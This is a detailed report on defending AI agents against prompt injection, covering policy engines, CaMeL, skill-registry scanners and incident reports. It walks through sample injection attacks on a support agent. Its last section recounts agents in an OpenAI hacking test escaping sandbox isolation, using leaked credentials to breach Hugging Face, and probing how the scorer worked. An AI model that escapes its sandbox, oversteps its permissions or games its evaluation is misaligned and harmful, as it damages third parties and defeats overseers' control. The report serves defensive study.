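An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the filter and a similar agent can easily make a few dozen automated attempts. Against the retailer's live agent, each attempt is a real email that staff may notice, and the attacker can't see the filter's score. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous resources, so their results don't show how much protection these obstacles would add.

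Limiting attempts seems to help. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models rather than filters. The most resistant model withstood 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts, but 66 per cent at the full budget. The retailer would get more from a text filter if somebody read its alerts and blocked repeat senders. The retailer would still need to limit what the agent can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack did no better than a standard one against a defence that sets such limits.

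## Controlled tests of guardrails that limit actions

Some guardrails start from the assumption that a deceptive email will get through and that the model may follow it. They restrict what the agent can do next, in five main ways:

- narrow credentials, which give the agent's key access only to what the task needs
- a policy engine, which checks each tool call against fixed rules
- a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses that the agent's code can reach
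- data-flow tracking, which records where information came from and who may receive it
- human approval for chosen actions

Each control covers something the others miss. A policy engine can't stop a thief who copies the agent's database key and logs in directly, but the thief gains little if the key gives access only to today's orders and expires at noon. Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents* (2026) describes a commercial system that combines such controls. Cisco's framework registers each agent under a responsible employee, gives it short-lived permissions for a specific task, and routes its tool traffic through one gateway.

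A sandbox matters most when the agent runs code, because a policy engine may inspect only the call that starts a script. However, agents can escape sandboxes, as some did in 2026.

### A policy for the support agent

Suppose the retailer writes these rules for the task of answering emails about late deliveries:

1. The agent may read emails that arrived today.
2. It may look up the order status and delivery address of any customer who wrote today. It may not change a record.
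3. It may send one reply per email, without attachments, and only to an address that wrote today.
4. The engine refuses every other call and logs the refusal.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, could express the recipient part of rule 3 like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"sendMessage",
  resource
) when {
  context.sendersToday.contains(context.recipient)
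};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the refusals in rule 4 need no code. The list of today's senders comes from outside the policy. The harness should get it from the mail server rather than from the model, because an attacker could trick the model into adding the attacker's address.

Now suppose an attacker sent one of the eight emails and hid in it an instruction to collect the other customers' addresses and send them to an outside mailbox.

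1. The harness adds the emails to the context, and the model follows the hidden instruction.
2. The model proposes to look up Jane Smith. She wrote today, so the engine allows the call. It can't tell that this look-up serves the attacker.
3. The model proposes to send Jane's address to the outside mailbox.
4. The engine compares the recipient with the list of today's senders, finds no match and refuses. The harness doesn't run the call, so nothing leaves the company.
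5. The harness logs the refusal and reports it to the model. If the model tries again, it gets the same answer.

The engine's rule compares two addresses, so the engine did not have to detect that the email was an attack. Rewording the attack eventually got past most text filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but rewording this email would not change the result of the comparison.

### An attack that the policy permits

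The attacker could instead adapt to the rule by having the hidden instruction ask for Jane's address in a reply to the attacker's own email. The attacker wrote today, so their address is on the list. The look-up is allowed and the reply has no attachment, so the agent sends Jane's address outside the company without breaking any rule. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* gives a similar example, in which a support agent retrieves restricted financial data and includes it in a reply to someone who isn't entitled to it.

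A better rule would allow information from a customer's record to go only to that customer. This requires data-flow tracking. The system labels each value when it leaves the database, here with "Jane Smith only", and copies the label to anything derived from that value. Before a message goes out, the engine checks whether the message's labels allow its recipient.

A language model writes the reply after reading everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which sources influenced which words. The cautious solution is for the reply to inherit every label in the context. But once the agent had looked up two customers, it couldn't reply to either of them.

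The retailer could avoid this by handling each email in a separate session, with a credential that opens only the sender's record. The attacker's email and Jane's data would then never be in the same context. This is close to David C's recommended design rule, which is to reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The agent would lose some useful abilities, such as noticing that two customers are complaining about the same delivery van.

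Some attacks would still work. The engine could not distinguish Jane from someone who had taken over her mailbox. An email could also get the agent to promise a refund, because the rules restrict recipients and data but not promises. The retailer would need a person to approve replies that offer money.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe CaMeL, a system that combines data-flow tracking with a strict order of work. It would handle the retailer's task roughly as follows:

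1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch the emails, extract the order number from each, look up the order, write a reply and send it to the sender.
2. A second model reads the emails and returns only the values the program needs, such as an order number. It can't call tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
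4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's policies.

An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the email. It can still change a value the program uses. For example, the attacker could give Jane's order number, and the program would look up Jane's order and prepare a reply to the attacker. The interpreter would stop the reply only if the retailer had written a policy that limits who may receive order data.

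On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. An earlier version of the paper reported 67 per cent for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. Even so, it reduced the number of completed tasks far less than two of the text filters in Nasr and colleagues' test, which nearly halved it with one model. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and set-ups.

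CaMeL's design makes some of the lost tasks impossible. If an employee writes "do what the email from my manager asks", the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. It also has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so it can fail when a tool's documentation doesn't explain what the results look like.

The security guarantee comes from the design. If the interpreter works correctly, injected text can't change the program, and a value can't reach a recipient the policies forbid. No list of test attacks could establish this, so AgentDojo is most useful here for measuring how much work the agent can no longer do. The guarantee still depends on correct policies, and it doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, such as an email that makes a summary misleading.

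*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to a less predictable setting, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it sees anything on the screen. An attacker can't add a branch but can change what the screen shows so that the agent takes a valid branch that is wrong for the situation. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The loss is much larger than CaMeL's on AgentDojo, probably because it is hard to plan for a screen in advance.

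Tallam builds on the same tradition of limited permissions and applies it to chains of agents. Each agent in a chain can pass on fewer permissions than it has, but never more. If C₁ is the set of permissions held by the employee and C₂ to Cₙ are those of the agents down the chain, the last agent can use only:

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose an employee is allowed to read orders, read payments and send messages. A planning agent can read orders and send messages, and a writing agent can read payments and send messages. When the employee's request reaches the writing agent through the planning agent, all three share only the permission to send messages. The writing agent therefore can't read payments for this request, even if somebody has deceived it.

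Tallam tested the core of this policy engine. Permissions shrank correctly in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds, whereas LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck needs about a second. The trials didn't measure how many attacks the engine would stop or how many tasks it would block, and Tallam leaves a test on a live agent benchmark to future work.

### Where to put the checks

A policy engine offers no protection if the agent can bypass it. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, published in August, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) borrow a solution from computer networks, where traffic has to pass through checkpoints that the connected computers don't control. In their design, a control plane that the agents can't reach stores the company's policies. A sidecar, a small program beside each agent, receives those policies and intercepts everything the agent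 tries to send or do.

The sidecar first selects the kind of check each action needs. It can use fixed rules to determine whether the support agent may write to a certain address. For questions that depend on context, such as whether a reply about a late parcel should include the customer's full address, it uses a second engine that evaluates the user's request, the current task and the sensitivity of the data. The sidecar then allows the action, removes some of the information, blocks the action or refers the decision to a person.

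Tran and colleagues argue that neither fixed rules nor checks that consider context are adequate alone. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, medical details may be appropriate in a health application but not in a restaurant booking. Checks that consider context can catch this, but existing ones usually leave the decision to a model, so they can't guarantee the result.

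Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might deceive the second engine by manipulating the context the agent supplies, so that the engine approves something it should refuse. The sidecar also checks only outgoing traffic, so a malicious email would still reach the agent. Agents may also create other agents or find new tools while they work, and nobody could have written rules for these beforehand. The paper offers a reference design without test results, so it supports an argument about where to put checks but doesn't measure how well they work.

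*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) spreads the checks over five layers, from loading a skill to running a command. Its prototype is for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use the tools on its owner's computer.

| Layer | What it protects | Check in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation scan | Skills, plugins and settings | Looks for malicious skills and unsafe settings |
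| Input sanitisation | Text that enters the context | Looks for injected instructions in tool results |
| Cognition protection | The agent's memory | Looks for suspicious changes to memory files |
| Decision alignment | The match between plan and request | Asks a language model to review the agent's response |
| Execution control | Files, services and the network | Blocks commands that match dangerous patterns |

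The layers share warnings. In one of two case studies, a skill's files don't match its description, but the evidence is too weak to justify blocking the skill, so the first layer records a warning. Later, during an ordinary programming task, the agent prepares to read a sensitive file and send it out. The fourth layer compares this plan with the user's request and the earlier warning, and the fifth tightens the agent's permissions and blocks the action. In the other case, a web page contains text meant to plant instructions in the agent's memory, and the third layer stops the change before it can affect later sessions.

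Zhang and colleagues report these two cases but no rates for attack success, false positives or task completion. They say they wanted to show how the layers cooperate, not to provide benchmark totals. Two attacks that the designers chose show that the layers can work together, but not how often they would.

The prototype also does less than the full design. Its last layer checks for dangerous command patterns, whereas the retailer's policy blocks everything it doesn't expressly allow. A message containing Jane's address includes no dangerous command, so the last layer would probably let it through and leave the decision to the model-based review. A false shared warning about a harmless skill could also restrict the agent for the rest of the session.

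### What open tools enforce

Companies that want such controls can start from open-source tools, which differ in what they restrict. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, from August 2026, describes Cedar as a way to set fixed, verifiable limits on what agents may do. Cedar decides whether a call is permitted, but other software has to intercept the call and enforce the decision. Cedar also keeps no record of the agent's earlier actions, a gap Tallam's engine is meant to fill. The retailer could pass that history to Cedar with each request, but Tallam considers this a poor solution for both correctness and speed.

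OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source runtime, the environment in which an agent's program runs. NVIDIA says OpenShell places controls in this environment rather than in the model or the application, so they restrict what the agent can see and do regardless of the model's output. Cisco's DefenseClaw adds automated security on top of OpenShell. NVIDIA's announcement includes no test results for either tool.

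Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes detection rules that update weekly from an open project, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026). The rules look for known attack patterns in places such as model inputs, tool-call arguments and skill files. In the project's own measurements, they caught 98.0 per cent of one collection of jailbreaks, 38.5 per cent of a broader set from the same source, and nothing in two academic collections, although every rule had passed its own tests. They mainly missed rephrased attacks. The project therefore recommends combining its rules with sandboxes, human review and a service that manages the agent's credentials. These figures measure text detection, so they are weak evidence of how well the toolkit would block a forbidden action.

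In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, which Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across several individually harmless actions. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, it analyses complete agent sessions and was inspired by Snort, a tool that searches network traffic for attacks, and by YARA's malware rules. The retailer might want a rule that matches whenever the agent reads one customer's record and then writes to someone else.

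Such a rule can keep Jane's address inside the company only if the check runs before the agent sends the message, because a check on the finished session can only alert staff after the address has been sent.

The table compares the four tools against the attack that got past the retailer's policy, in which the agent replies to the attacker with Jane's address. The answers are inferences from descriptions of what the tools do, not test results.

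| Tool | What it restricts or detects | Would it stop the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Individual actions, by fixed rules | Only if other software supplies the label on Jane's data |
| OpenShell | What the agent's program can reach | Probably not, because the agent needs to send email |
| Agent Governance Toolkit's detection rules | Known attack patterns | Only if the text matches a pattern |
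| Project Quarry | Sequences of actions | Yes, if someone has written the rule and it runs in time |

Other projects also search for harmful sequences. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained language models for this purpose, using 80,851 examples from public security sources and 35,026 synthetic records of agent activity. Synthetic records make up for a shortage of real ones, but a model trained on them may not recognise real attacks. Snowflake uses a two-stage detector internally and reports that extra context improved its accuracy, though the company was testing its own product.

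Uber has released parts of a system that reconstructs each agent's activity from the original request to the outcome. NVIDIA says the system handles more than 200,000 sessions a day. This shows that a company can monitor agents on a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system catches. At that scale, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of sessions would give staff about 200 false alarms a day. Uber's system runs an efficient first check and then investigates serious threats more closely, which could reduce that workload.

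Most of the evidence for these tools comes from developers' own descriptions and measurements. A convincing outside test would run each tool with a working agent, let attackers adapt to its rules, and report both completed tasks and successful attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* comes closer to this, but it doesn't show whether the retailer's own rules would withstand adaptive attacks.

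### What the restrictions cost

Someone has to write the policies that these guardrails enforce. The retailer needed only four rules for its email task, and the first version still allowed Jane's address to leak. Tran and colleagues want every permission to be off until a policy grants it and specifies the destination, type of data and purpose. A company with 20 agents that each use ten tools would then have to make 200 decisions about single tools, plus another 1,800 if it considered every ordered pair of different tools within each agent. It would probably write rules only for the most dangerous pairs, such as reading private data and then sending a message.

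Software can take over some of this work. NVIDIA reports that Red Hat founded asago, an open-source project that translates a company's governance requirements into limits on its running agents. Somebody still has to check that the translation is right. Staff will notice an overly strict rule the same day because the agent can't finish its work, but nobody may notice an overly loose one until an attacker uses it. Complaints will therefore tend to make policies looser over time unless the company also tests them with attacks.

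Correct rules also block legitimate work. A rule that releases order data only to registered addresses would refuse a customer who writes from an unregistered office address or asks the retailer to send a copy to her husband. If this happened with one of the eight emails each morning, an employee could answer that one by hand and the agent would still save time. Such exceptions would be much more common with a general-purpose assistant.

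An engine can sometimes do better than refuse a call. Tallam lists six other responses, including reducing the agent's permissions, changing the details of the call and waiting until a condition is met. For example, the retailer's engine could remove the customer's home address from the reply before letting it go to the office address.

Asking a person is the most flexible response, but people's attention is limited. An employee can manage eight approvals a morning, but 800 would take almost four and a half hours at 20 seconds each. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the employee would probably stop reading them carefully. Axelsson made a similar inference about operators who see too many false alarms. Debenedetti and colleagues also mention this kind of fatigue as a problem for CaMeL, which may have to ask the user when a policy blocks a step.

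The retailer could ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo or fall outside the usual rules, such as a refund or a message to a new address. The approval screen should show the recipient and data from the tool call, because the agent's explanation may be misleading.

Separate sessions and narrow credentials would prevent the theft of other customers' data through the support agent, with few rules and little lost work. An agent that writes software or browses the web needs many more permissions, so it will have to either work under looser rules or ask for approval more often.

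## Scanners at work in public skill registries

The retailer can give its own agent narrow credentials, but a registry has to judge a skill without knowing who will use it or with what permissions. Some registries therefore run several scanners on every skill and publish the verdicts. Researchers can use these verdicts to see how scanners behave on tens of thousands of real skills, although nobody knows which of those skills are malicious.

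### Three scanners on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry for the OpenClaw assistant. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, released scan results for 67,453 skills, the latest public version of each on 31 May 2026. The team works for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. The three scanners look at different things:

- VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses.
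- ClawHub's own static analysis searches the files for patterns such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to find risks in a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, such as broader permissions than the task needs.

VirusTotal flagged 7.7 per cent of the skills, static analysis 6.6 per cent and SkillSpector 48.7 per cent. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of those, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one scanner and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

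The 81.9 per cent figure overstates how much the scanners disagree. Of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. It flagged so many skills that at least 23,197 of them would have had no second flag even if the other two scanners had flagged only skills that SkillSpector also flagged.

### Agreement beyond chance

Simple agreement has the opposite problem. Two scanners that each pass more than 90 per cent of skills will agree on most of them even if they flag skills at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here are the counts for VirusTotal and static analysis, worked out from the published overlaps:

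| | Static analysis flags | Static analysis doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags | 586 | 4,639 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal doesn't flag | 3,848 | 58,380 | 62,228 |
| Total | 4,434 | 63,019 | 67,453 |

The two scanners gave the same answer for 586 + 58,380 skills, or 87.42 per cent. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, they would have agreed on 86.70 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

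kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) ≈ 0.054

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The other two pairs scored 0.045 (VirusTotal and SkillSpector) and 0.082 (static analysis and SkillSpector).

Those two scores could not have been high. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, their kappa would have been only about 0.16, because SkillSpector flagged so many others. VirusTotal and static analysis flag skills at similar rates, so their kappa could have reached about 0.91. Their actual kappa of 0.054 is therefore the strongest sign of real disagreement.

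### Why the registry's verdict is a poor yardstick

ClawHub also gives each skill an overall verdict. A language model reads the three scanners' results, the skill's origin and its moderation history, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each class.

| Registry verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
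|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal helped to determine the label against which the table compares it, so the last row's figures, 72.8 per cent for VirusTotal and 6.8 per cent for SkillSpector, do not measure the share of malicious skills each scanner catches. The model that gave the verdicts had already received VirusTotal's results. The registry also acts on those results directly. OpenClaw says it used VirusTotal to flag skills containing known malware and ban their publishers automatically, and the security firm Socket reports that from February, ClawHub blocked downloads of any skill VirusTotal classified as malicious. The bans may also have removed from the data some malicious skills that VirusTotal had detected.

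SkillSpector's 6.8 per cent is also hard to interpret because Koc and colleagues count a missing or failed scan as "not flagged". They describe most of the malicious group as falling outside SkillSpector's "resolved" results, which may mean that SkillSpector never returned a verdict on many of those skills.

The "malicious" label covers more than malware. One skill labelled malicious openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry may reasonably ban such a skill even if it doesn't harm the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues call their labels "silver-standard" and ask others not to treat them as the truth.

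### A check by human reviewers

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. In June 2026, 61,990 listings had usable results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38 per cent. All three flagged only 446, so almost all the agreement was on skills that none of them flagged.

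To judge a skill fairly, the reviewers needed the exact files that the scanners had seen. The researchers' copy of the registry's file archive dated from March, so they kept only the 276 listings whose current version still matched it file by file. They sampled 180 of these, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two experienced reviewers labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results and settled disagreements by discussion. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader test than whether it was malicious.

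The results below are weighted to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

The language-model scanner found the most problems but also raised the most false alarms. The precision figures are too uncertain to rank it against static analysis. The reviewers thought 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner flagged deserved a flag, so a clean result from all three was weak evidence that a skill was safe.

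This is better evidence than a comparison with the registry's verdict, because the reviewers didn't see the scanners' results. However, the 276 skills are less than half a per cent of the listings, and none had changed since March. Xiong and Zhang don't claim that the rates apply to the whole registry.

### Five scanners and the surrounding code

Skills.sh, another marketplace, lists skills that mostly stay in their authors' GitHub repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 of its skills. Skills.sh already used three of them, from Gen, Snyk and Socket. The researchers ran Cisco's scanner and a classifier based on GPT-5.3 themselves.

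| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

All five scanners flagged the same 33 skills, only 0.12 per cent of the total. Socket's scanner, which flagged the smallest share, flagged about 4 per cent of the Skills.sh listings it scanned. At that rate, all five could have agreed on at most about 1,000 skills here. If they had flagged skills independently, they would probably have agreed on fewer than one, so the scanners share some signal, though not much.

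The researchers then examined whether a skill's surrounding project explained the alert. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier rated as high-risk. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and up to three of the project's code files. The researchers combined this comparison with the project's age, activity and popularity into a score out of 100.

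The figure given earlier, 15 suspicious pairings of a skill and a project out of 2,887, is based on an unusual definition that covers only cases where the skill fits its project and the project itself looks suspicious. This count could miss a malicious skill in an otherwise legitimate project. By another measure, 121 pairings had weak support from their projects, meaning a combined score below 40.

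Two researchers also checked 20 random repositories by hand. The 18 that were still online all looked harmless, but a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15 per cent being malicious. The evidence suggests that many alerts were false but doesn't establish how many. Checking each pairing costs about one US cent, so a marketplace could afford to do it regularly. This wouldn't work for ClawHub, because authors can upload a skill there with no GitHub project around it.

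### Are the scanners unreliable, or do they measure different risks?

OpenClaw attributes the low overlap to each scanner covering a different kind of risk, and some cases fit this explanation well. One ClawHub skill copies meeting notes to local files using the login session on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while the registry rated it clean because the skill discloses what it does. Such a skill contains nothing for an antivirus engine to detect, so a low malware rating and a high SkillSpector score can both be right.

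People also agree much more when they answer the same question. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers apply written criteria to accidental security flaws in ClawHub skills. The reviewers' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.62 for flaws in the skill's own code to 1.0 for risky installation commands. They reviewed only cases a detector had already flagged, so their agreement is only loosely comparable with that of the scanners.

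The same study shows that an alert can correctly identify a risk and still matter little. Half of the skills whose software dependencies could be identified relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, but an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3 per cent of those affected skills.

Scanners that use a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next, so differences in the risks they look for don't fully explain their disagreements. For *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran such scanners three times on the same skills with the same settings. On 129 real skills, SkillSpector changed its verdict at least once for 57 per cent, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub also uses, for 64 per cent, and Cisco's scanner for 16 per cent. These were hard cases, since even the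 harmless skills had once been labelled malicious. But SkillSpector also changed its verdict on 12 to 42 per cent of the skills in six other collections. Its overall accuracy barely changed between runs, so average scores would not reveal the inconsistency.

Yang and colleagues found that the most common reason scanners blocked harmless skills was that the skills accessed passwords, keys or local data, often for an ordinary purpose.

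Both explanations are therefore partly right. Random variation can't explain the gap between VirusTotal and static analysis in the same way, because fixed pattern rules give the same answer every time. It is more plausible that the two look for different things, but the overlap counts can't confirm this.

### What the verdicts can't settle

Data on how much two scanners' flags overlap cannot show which scanner is better, because the same overlap is consistent with either one being perfect. If VirusTotal's 5,225 flags were exactly the dangerous skills on ClawHub, static analysis would have a precision of 13 per cent. If static analysis had flagged exactly the dangerous skills instead, VirusTotal's precision would be 11 per cent.

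A registry could measure how much its verdict depends on one scanner by repeating the assessment without that scanner's results. This would expose the circularity but wouldn't show which verdict was right.

Running skills in a sandbox provides more direct evidence of harm, but the results can still depend on scanners if their alerts determine which skills are run. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) ran a skill only if their own first stage and a marketplace scanner had both flagged it. Their sandbox could therefore confirm some alerts but couldn't find attacks that all the marketplace scanners had missed.

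Labels from earlier research also need checking. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 real skills labelled as malicious in a widely used collection and confirmed only 95. To estimate recall properly, reviewers must check a random sample of skills, including many that no scanner flagged, without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Xiong and Zhang's check comes closest to this, but it used a small and unusual pool of skills.

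### Buying more than one scanner

Xiong and Zhang's published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved review. That figure allows a rough test of whether scanners that flag different skills complement each other.

| Rule | Skills deserving review that it flags (of about 107) | Other skills that it flags (of about 169) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner alone | 65 | 32 |
| Any of the three scanners | 70 | 52 |

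The other two scanners found about five more problems but also raised about 20 more false alarms. If the scanners' misses had been independent, the three together would have caught about 77 per cent of the problems. They caught about 65 per cent, so scanners can miss the same skills even when they seldom flag the same ones. The sample is small, and the reviewers' broad test may understate what VirusTotal adds against known malware.

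Voting among scanners doesn't solve this. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have blocked 53 per cent of the registry and still passed 50 of the 206 skills it classed as malicious. Requiring flags from two of the three scanners would have caught at most 34 of the 206. These counts rely on the registry's own verdicts, so they show how voting rules behave on real scan results but don't measure how many attacks the rules would stop.

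The retailer should therefore buy a second scanner to cover a specific gap. An antivirus check on bundled files pairs well with a scanner that reads instructions, since they inspect different things. Before adding a third scanner, the retailer could run a trial and have someone read the skills that only the new scanner flags. If few of those alerts are correct, the scanner isn't worth its cost. The retailer should also run any scanner that uses a language model several times on the same skills before relying on the verdict from a single run.

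An organisation should ask each scanner vendor what happens when the scanner can't read a file. On Hugging Face, Protect AI's scanner gave files in a format it didn't support the label "No issue", according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious ClawHub skill that got past both VirusTotal and the registry's own assessment because its file exceeded their size limits. Another scanner with a similar limit would have missed it too.

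*Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that most scanners examine one skill at a time, so they can miss an attack that chains together two skills that are harmless on their own. The retailer would have to cover that risk by limiting what its agent can do.

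## Incident reports and what each defence could have changed

For each incident below, the questions are what a scanner could have detected, what a guardrail could have stopped, and whom an earlier warning could have helped. Investigators answer some of these questions, and readers have to infer the other answers.

### Three small cases

Unit 42 established that the oversized ClawHub skill got past two scanners because of their size limits. The rest of this paragraph is inference. If the registry had withheld every skill it couldn't scan, it would have stopped this one without having to recognise it as malicious. A company that installed the skill anyway could have limited the damage with narrow credentials and a sandbox. The most useful early warning would have been to tell the scanners' makers about the size limits, because other attackers could exploit the same gap with different files.

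Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that had over 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of being notified. If the installations were spread evenly over the month, only about 27,000 would fall within those 12 hours, so noticing the skill a week earlier would have spared far more people than removing it faster.

The Australian Signals Directorate took the gym case from a news report, and the effects of each defence described here are inferences. A scanner would have had nothing malicious to find. Requiring the assistant to get approval before changing anyone else's booking would have protected the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. The gym could also have made its booking system enforce the gym's rules, which would have covered every visitor's assistant. A warning might have helped other gyms using the same software.

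### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is reported in much more detail. It began with an OpenAI test of how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have interfered with the test.

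Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

The agents could discuss tasks because they all installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally. They turned it into a message board and later into a route to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI models, and one of the three investigators came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

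On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. The next day the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed dataset files. OpenAI reports that the agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

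Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The IT firm noze summarised Hugging Face's later, longer report in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to that summary, the material the agents reached included five datasets of benchmark solutions, and the agents read an internal database but didn't extract it in bulk.

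| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and takes it offline. |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and reports a flaw to JFrog. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
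| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a warning without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly says that its models were responsible. |

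The public warning came five days after the first breach. No one outside the two companies learned where the attack had come from until five days after that.

### An attack without an attacker

OpenAI's agents made the malicious components themselves, starting with ordinary tools and a task from OpenAI. Unlike in most incidents, nobody planted a malicious component or sent the agents a deceptive message. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

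The companies at first gave a simple explanation of the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret strings. They held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

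If METR is right, locking away the solutions would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The first signs of the hacking-test incident appeared in office work. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to break into Artifactory to get them, but failed. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. The model had received rewards for some of those attempts.

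The retailer's agent could face a similar obstacle if the order database were down. If an old email contained a colleague's password, the agent could use it without a stranger telling it to.

### Which controls failed

| Organisation | Control | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation from the internet | A shared internal service gave the agents an indirect route out. |
| OpenAI | Isolation between agents | The agents shared a service that didn't keep their activity separate. |
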